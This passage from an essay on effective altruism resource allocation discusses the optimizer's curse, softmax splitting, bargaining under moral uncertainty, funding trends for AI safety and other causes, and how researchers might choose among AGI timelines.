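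Kulveit and Leech's argument from the optimizer's curse is weaker. If ten options are equally good and each estimate contains independent, bell-shaped noise, the highest estimate will be too high by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise on average. The error shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to the paper that named the curse, published figures for three options. If all three are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the chooser finds the best option 73% of the time. At three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is only 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time.

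*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, attributes the error to the forecast, not the choice. Smith and Winkler's original paper corrects for it by pulling each estimate towards what one would have guessed beforehand, with a stronger pull on noisier estimates. Suppose the number of lives that charities save per million dollars varies around zero with a standard deviation of 100. An estimate whose noise has a standard deviation of 50 should keep 100² ÷ (100² + 50²), or 80%, of its size. If the noise is 200, it should keep only 20%. A well-studied charity with an estimate of 250 lives then drops to 200, while a speculative one drops from 600 to 120. The correction reverses the ranking, but a small donor should still give everything to the charity now ranked first.

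Spreading the money is a poor substitute for this correction. Suppose ten charities come from the same range, all with noise of 200. The one with the highest estimate actually saves about 69 lives per million dollars on average, whereas an equal split among the top three saves 48. Kulveit and Leech want insurance against missing the true best option, but here that insurance reduces the expected good by almost a third.

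The case for spreading effort is stronger if nobody knows which estimates are noisy, because nobody can then shrink them by the right amounts and a wild guess will too often rank first. Backing several options can be better in that situation, which is probably closer to real cause prioritisation than one with known error bars.

### When splitting guarantees failure

Returns do not always diminish. Suppose 100 people can work on two equally valuable projects, and each project achieves nothing with fewer than 60 people. Softmax gives projects with equal scores equal shares at every temperature, so it assigns 50 people to each and both fail. If each person tossed a coin instead, there would be only about a 6% chance of either project reaching 60. Using a single coin toss to send the whole group to one project would guarantee a success.

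The price of anarchy has no upper limit in this case. When the group is split 50 and 50, nobody can make either project succeed by switching alone, so well-meaning maximisers can get stuck at a total of zero unless they coordinate to concentrate their effort.

Kulveit and Leech say that an actor with a large share of the resources can exploit increasing returns and escape from positions that a small donor could not. A commenter thought that organisations have increasing returns but that whole causes do not, to any significant degree, and the authors' side agreed. If that is right, a community can spread across causes as long as each one gets enough resources for a whole organisation. Small exploratory shares remain a problem. Softmax at temperature 0.5 gave the third cause in the earlier example 2%, which in a community of 100 is two people, perhaps too few to find out whether the cause is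 any good.

### Splitting between moral outlooks

Plant also asked whether the post was about people who are sure of their values or people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Neither of the two standard approaches to moral uncertainty supports splitting resources as such. One is to act on the theory one finds most plausible. The other is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by how strongly each theory favours it, weighting the scores by one's "credences" (confidence in each theory), and picking the option with the highest total.

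Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, show what the second approach does with a donor called Jane. She has 60% credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming is worth five times a dollar spent on soup kitchens, and 40% credence in a theory that says the reverse. If she gives d% of her money to deworming, the expected choiceworthiness is

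0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d

This rises with d, so she should give everything to deworming, which scores 340, compared with 308 for a 60/40 split. Maximising can still produce 60/40 if returns diminish in just the right way, for example if they are logarithmic and each theory assigns value only to its own charity. Kaczmarek and colleagues regard such cases as coincidences.

Their intuition is that Jane should split her money in proportion to her credences. They note that some effective altruists already seem to do this, including Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions of dollars. Splitting money this way is one form of worldview diversification.

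A strict proportional rule, however, gives no guidance to someone who must choose one thing or the other, and it can waste all the resources being divided. Suppose Jane is equally torn between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the two donations cancel out, although malaria nets would have been better than nothing on both theories.

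Kaczmarek and colleagues solve this with an imaginary market. Each theory has a representative who owns a share of the money equal to Jane's credence in that theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals. If no deal would benefit both, as with deworming and soup kitchens, each spends their own share and the money is split 60/40. If a deal would benefit both, they choose the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get without a deal. This rule is called the Nash bargaining solution.

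In the birth example, let f, c and m be the fractions of spending that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the outcomes as 10f − 10c + 3m for the first theory and −10f + 10c + 3m for the second. Without a deal, f and c are both 0.5 and both scores are zero. The product of the gains is 9m² − 100(f − c)², which is largest when m is 1, so both representatives agree to spend everything on nets.

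The market does not require a common scale for the two theories. Multiplying the scores of Jane's second theory by ten in the deworming case changes the expected choiceworthiness to 2,060 − 13.6d, so maximising it would mean giving everything to soup kitchens, but the bargain stays at 60/40. Advocates of maximising think that theories can share a scale, and that moral uncertainty should be treated like any other kind. Kaczmarek and colleagues doubt the first claim, and think that someone torn between theories should look for a good compromise instead of a good gamble. They also count it in the market's favour that a theory with very little credence cannot take over the whole budget just because the stakes are astronomical according to that theory.

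The bargaining account justifies splitting effort without a temperature, but it covers only disagreement about values. Each representative still spends their share on whatever their theory ranks highest, so if people share one moral view and are unsure only about the facts, the account gives them no reason to fund their second-best cause. It suits a community whose members hold different moral views, since they can actually make such deals with one another, which Ord calls moral trade.

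## What the dispute implies for work on AI risk

Kulveit and Leech end by complaining that effective altruists admire people who devote themselves to AI, the cause 80,000 Hours ranks first, but don't much admire people who do anything else. They don't blame 80,000 Hours, whose staff understand and communicate the case for spreading effort across causes.

One commenter feared readers would conclude that fewer people should enter AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. The commenter thought too few effective altruists entered it, because they underestimated the risk, found the work intimidating or disliked the culture around it. One author agreed that people could misuse the argument, but pointed out that both spend most of their time on AI. Their focus on AI is consistent with the post, since softmax still gives the top-ranked cause the largest share of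 effort.

Another participant thought that too few people work on alignment, but too large a share of effective altruists do. Both can be true. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted about 1,100 full-time staff at AI safety organisations, 600 in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The count misses many academics, but it is still tiny. Universities and governments could double it without taking anyone away from work on pandemics or farm animals.

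The two sides also disagreed about where the most capable people go, though neither had data. The first commenter thought that many went into grantmaking, philosophy and general research, which left AI short of good judgement. The other side replied that whole areas were losing direction because their best people kept leaving for AI, including some areas that AI safety might depend on.

### A portfolio for other reasons

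The most detailed response came from a commenter who was apparently Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours. The commenter agreed that the community should have a portfolio of causes but doubted many of the post's reasons.

Kulveit and Leech put the value of information first among their further reasons to depart from argmax. The commenter replied that much of the uncertainty about a cause concerns its scale and neglectedness, and that people learn little about either by working on it. They usually learn more from research that compares causes. Exploration also favours poorly understood causes that might turn out to be the best. For longtermists, who give great weight to effects on the far future, that means a range of obscure candidates, not global health or factory farming. One of the authors disagreed about the value of information but accepted that softmax implies backing long shots.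 So someone at a malaria charity can defend working there on grounds of diminishing returns or personal fit, but hardly on grounds of exploration.

The commenter thought people oversell diminishing returns too. If AI safety is short of mentors this year, newcomers may do better to build their skills and wait than to switch to another cause. The commenter also argued that a tenfold advantage might take roughly tenfold relative growth to erase, using AI safety and pandemic work as the example.

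Funding for AI safety can grow quickly without growing much relative to funding for other causes. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the grantmaker Coefficient Giving reports committing $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and then to more than $150 million partway through 2026. On these figures, the AI budget would grow about sixfold in two years but stay between five and seven times the size of the biosecurity budget. The figures cover only one funder, but they suggest that AI's growth has done little to change its priority relative to biosecurity.

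The commenter's biggest reason for spreading effort across causes was personal fit, along with opportunities unique to a particular person. These can change how much good someone does by orders of magnitude, so even if work on AI did ten times as much good on average, many people would still do more good in other causes.

For a longtermist, the commenter suggested this split:

| Share | What it funds |
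|---|---|
| 50% | The top one to three issues |
| 20% | The next couple of issues |
| 20% | Exploring a wide range of issues that might be the best |
| 10% | Other popular issues |

The commenter gave no calculation for these numbers, but they include a budget for exploration that does not depend on how good the unexplored issues currently look, which softmax lacks. Spread over 20 issues, this budget would give each 1%. The commenter was less sure how to allow for doubts about longtermism. Someone with such doubts might still devote everything to AI, or might give nearer-term causes a share that matches their confidence in those causes.

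### Where the money and people go

A later comment said that effective altruists already divided their resources roughly as the post recommends, and that the bigger problem was that working on anything except AI or the movement itself could be demoralising. It cited estimates by Todd in 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021). By these very rough figures, AI received 10% of the movement's $416 million in 2019, and 18% of its most engaged members worked on it. Global health received 44% of the money, and 6% of those members worked on it. Valuing a year's work at $100,000, Todd put AI's share of money and labour combined at 13%. People at a 2020 meeting of movement leaders, many of them from longtermist organisations, thought it should be 28%.

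Funding has since shifted between causes. Moore (2026), writing for the charity Giving What We Can, made rough estimates of 2025 funding in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. The table compares them with Todd's estimates, although the two sets don't cover exactly the same donors.

| Cause | All donors, 2019 | All donors, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 44% | 50% | 35% |
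| Catastrophic risks, including AI | 22% | 30% | 50% |
| Animal welfare | 13% | 10% | 10% |
| Other or unclear | 20% | 10% | 5% |

These figures don't show a community that gives everything to its top cause. The shift towards catastrophic risks also comes largely from one funder, Coefficient Giving. Excluding that funder, the share going to catastrophic risks fell from about 20% in 2024 to about 10% in 2025.

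Longtermist spending has become much more concentrated. In 2019 AI and biosecurity each received about $40 million, other catastrophic risks $11 million, and all other long-term work less than $2 million. Compared with the suggested split, this portfolio lacked exploration. Todd thought the largest proportional gap was in broad longtermist work, such as improving how institutions make decisions, and wanted people to explore whether any of it deserved much more money. By 2025 AI received 84% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI and biosecurity together. That puts well over 50% into one issue if the list of issues counts AI as one, but not necessarily if it counts AI as several.

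Career advice has narrowed as well. 80,000 Hours announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that it would concentrate on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. It had ranked AI first since 2016, but would now do little or no research on careers in unrelated causes. It called this a bet, acknowledged that other areas would become more neglected, and invited people to start new organisations to cover them. It also said that not everyone who wants to maximise their impact should work on AI.

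One critic complained that 80,000 Hours was treating the question of how to do the most good as settled. Arden Koehler replied that organisations have always had to aim at some intermediate outcome. That is a fair defence of one organisation, since a community of specialists can still cover many causes. But if many people copy 80,000 Hours' top answer, as Kulveit and Leech say they do, its decision to specialise affects much more than its own work. The people it advises will also find it harder to learn about other options.

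In August 2026 EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of many donors, replaced its Long-Term Future Fund with a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund had made more than 820 grants since 2017, worth just under $35 million. The new one will support work on biosecurity and nuclear weapons only where it overlaps with AI. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, the old fund's former head gives other demands on the managers' time and the legal difficulty of unusual grants as reasons for the closure, and adds that the fund had already come to focus mostly on AI. The closure did not reflect a view that other risks no longer matter, but small donors have still lost a fund with a broad longtermist remit. They will soon lose another, because Longview Philanthropy is closing its Emerging Challenges Fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.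 Donors who want to spread their money have one new option, a fund from the research group Rethink Priorities that covers several causes.

### If the AI money arrives

Kulveit and Leech wrote about total allocation with governments in mind, but noted that it would also apply if effective altruism became much larger. That growth may now be happening. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to intended philanthropic spending, with much of it going at first to making the arrival of advanced AI go well.

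The seven founders of the AI company Anthropic have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, based that estimate on the last private share price. Each founder held about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the company's November listing price of $83, 80% of the seven founders' shares would be worth about $112 billion. *Anthropic Founders' $112 Billion Giving Pledge Isn't Legally Binding, Filings Show* (Faisal, 2026) cites the same figure from the Associated Press.

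In its own filing, the company describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. In *Noah Birnbaum's Quick takes* on the EA Forum, Birnbaum (2025) asked for the best case against expecting the money. Marcus Abramovitch replied that some Anthropic employees had made binding agreements to donate, but that he knew of nothing binding the founders, and that very few people who promise to give away great wealth do so effectively. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* noted that rich people have tended to give about 1–1.5% a year, whereas Ransohoff assumed something like 10% in her estimates. The contributor thought Ransohoff's total might be far too high or far too low.

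A year's spending at 1.5% of $112 billion is $1.7 billion, and at 10% it is $11 billion. If most of even the smaller sum went to AI safety, it would exceed the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit there in 2026. These donors would then be making a total allocation, not a marginal one. The same money would matter less at the margin in global health, where governments already spend far more. There is also plenty of room for funding outside AI. In July 2026 the Center for Global Development, a think tank, published one post arguing that donors could spend $50 billion a year effectively and another proposing a huge vaccination programme. Both are listed in its *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* (2026).

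In the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving describes its old approach as "marginalist", meaning that it moved money between causes until an extra dollar did about the same good in each. The CEO argues for giving less attention to such trade-offs and more to building what large problems need, because many of the best grant opportunities did not exist until staff had recruited a founder or helped create an organisation.

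Expected future funding also affects when to spend. EA Funds reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 funding for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly because it expects more donors later. If returns are logarithmic and a cause's budget is about to grow tenfold, a dollar given now does ten times as much good as a dollar given afterwards. A careful maximiser would therefore spend early if the growth is likely enough, but softmax has no term for timing.

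### How a broad cause can look ten times better

Large donors who rely on ITN scores can also fool themselves by defining a cause too broadly. Suppose a programme aims to vaccinate 100 people, and doubling its effort would reach 50 of them. Someone then redefines the problem to include 100,000 more unvaccinated people in a war zone whom the programme cannot reach. Importance rises about 1,000-fold, while neglectedness stays the same because nobody is working on the extra people.

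Doubling the effort would still reach only 50 people, so tractability should fall from 50% to about 0.05%, leaving the overall score unchanged. But many evaluators use a rule of thumb that most problems differ in tractability by no more than a factor of 100. If they cut it only to 0.5%, doubling the effort appears to reach 500 people, and the same work looks ten times better even though only the definition has changed.

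This mistake is easy to make with broad AI causes. "Preparing for the intelligence explosion" (a period in which AI rapidly speeds up its own improvement) could include making sure that people divide up the resources of space well. That might be immensely important, but people today may have almost no way to influence it. Evaluators can make a similar error by defining importance broadly and effort narrowly. If they compare the whole value of a good outcome from AI with only the 1,100 people at AI safety organisations, they leave out everyone in universities, companies and governments who also affects that outcome.

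Softmax does not protect against such errors. At temperature 1, a cause wrongly scored 10 instead of 1 would get almost all the effort, leaving very little for an equally good rival. It is safer to estimate what a specific project would change and compare that with the best project in another cause. AI may well still come out on top, but its advantage would no longer depend on where somebody drew the boundary between causes.

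### Choosing within AI safety

People who have chosen to work on AI risk still have to decide which AGI timeline to prepare for. *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines* suggests that newcomers write down how likely they think AGI is to arrive in 2027, 2032 and 2042, and what they would do if they were certain of each date. They then estimate how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe in its own scenario, multiply that by the scenario's probability, and follow the plan with the highest result.

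The method can justify preparing for a date that seems less likely. Suppose a student gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2042. Starting research now would achieve 2 units if AGI came in 2032, while taking a doctorate first would achieve 4 units if it came in 2042. Multiplying each probability by the units achieved gives 1.2 for starting now and 1.6 for the doctorate, so the student should take the doctorate.

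But this calculation leaves out what each plan would achieve in the other scenario. If starting now would also achieve 2 units by 2042, its full expected value is 2. If the doctorate would come too late to help in 2032, its expected value is still 1.6, so starting now is better. The post suggests blending plans for people who are averse to risk, but here someone who simply maximises expected value would also prefer the plan that works in both scenarios. A commenter proposed estimating the value of a whole strategy over successive periods, including the chance to change course if AGI has not arrived, which is closer to the full calculation. Another pointed out that people learn more from some plans than from others about timelines and their own abilities, so revisiting a plan often is not enough if the plan yields little new evidence.

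People who agree about timelines can still have good reasons to choose differently. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future is worth 30–50% more in the 2035 world than in the 2027 world. At the top of that range, someone who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 world would need to cut it by more than 1.5 points in the 2027 world to do more good there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers may well manage this, because skilled people are scarce when time is short. Funders have more leverage in the 2035 world, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums. So the field would spread out to some extent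 even if everyone did the work that suited them best.

Funders have a stronger reason to spread their funding, because they choose for many people at once. Coefficient Giving says that it has no single theory of how to make AI go well and backs work that seems useful in many futures. One of its teams plans for short timelines, while its other AI teams plan for several. Its chief executive has also written a letter defending small, speculative grants. One example is the $250,000 it gave in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, which now trains around 100 researchers in each cohort. The letter's examples were chosen because they succeeded, so they show that small grants can have very large effects but not how often they do.

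A funder can spread its bets without making its grants equal or small. In 2025 Coefficient Giving divided $157 million for technical safety among more than 200 grants. In 2026 it approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution, led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. If research groups have increasing returns, a funder may do best by making a few large grants and many small trial grants. Softmax would produce that pattern only by chance.

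The advice on timelines includes considering what would happen if everyone followed it. Suppose 100 equally skilled researchers all give AGI a 60% chance of arriving in 2032 and a 40% chance of arriving in 2042, and the value of preparing for each date grows with the logarithm of the number of people doing so. The best split is 60 to 40, but if each applies the method without looking at the others, all 100 prepare for 2032. If 70 are already preparing for 2032 and 30 for 2042, a newcomer adds more by preparing for 2042, even if they think 2032 is more likely. To make that choice, the newcomer needs to know roughly how many people are preparing for each date, which a funder with hundreds of grants can estimate more easily than a student.
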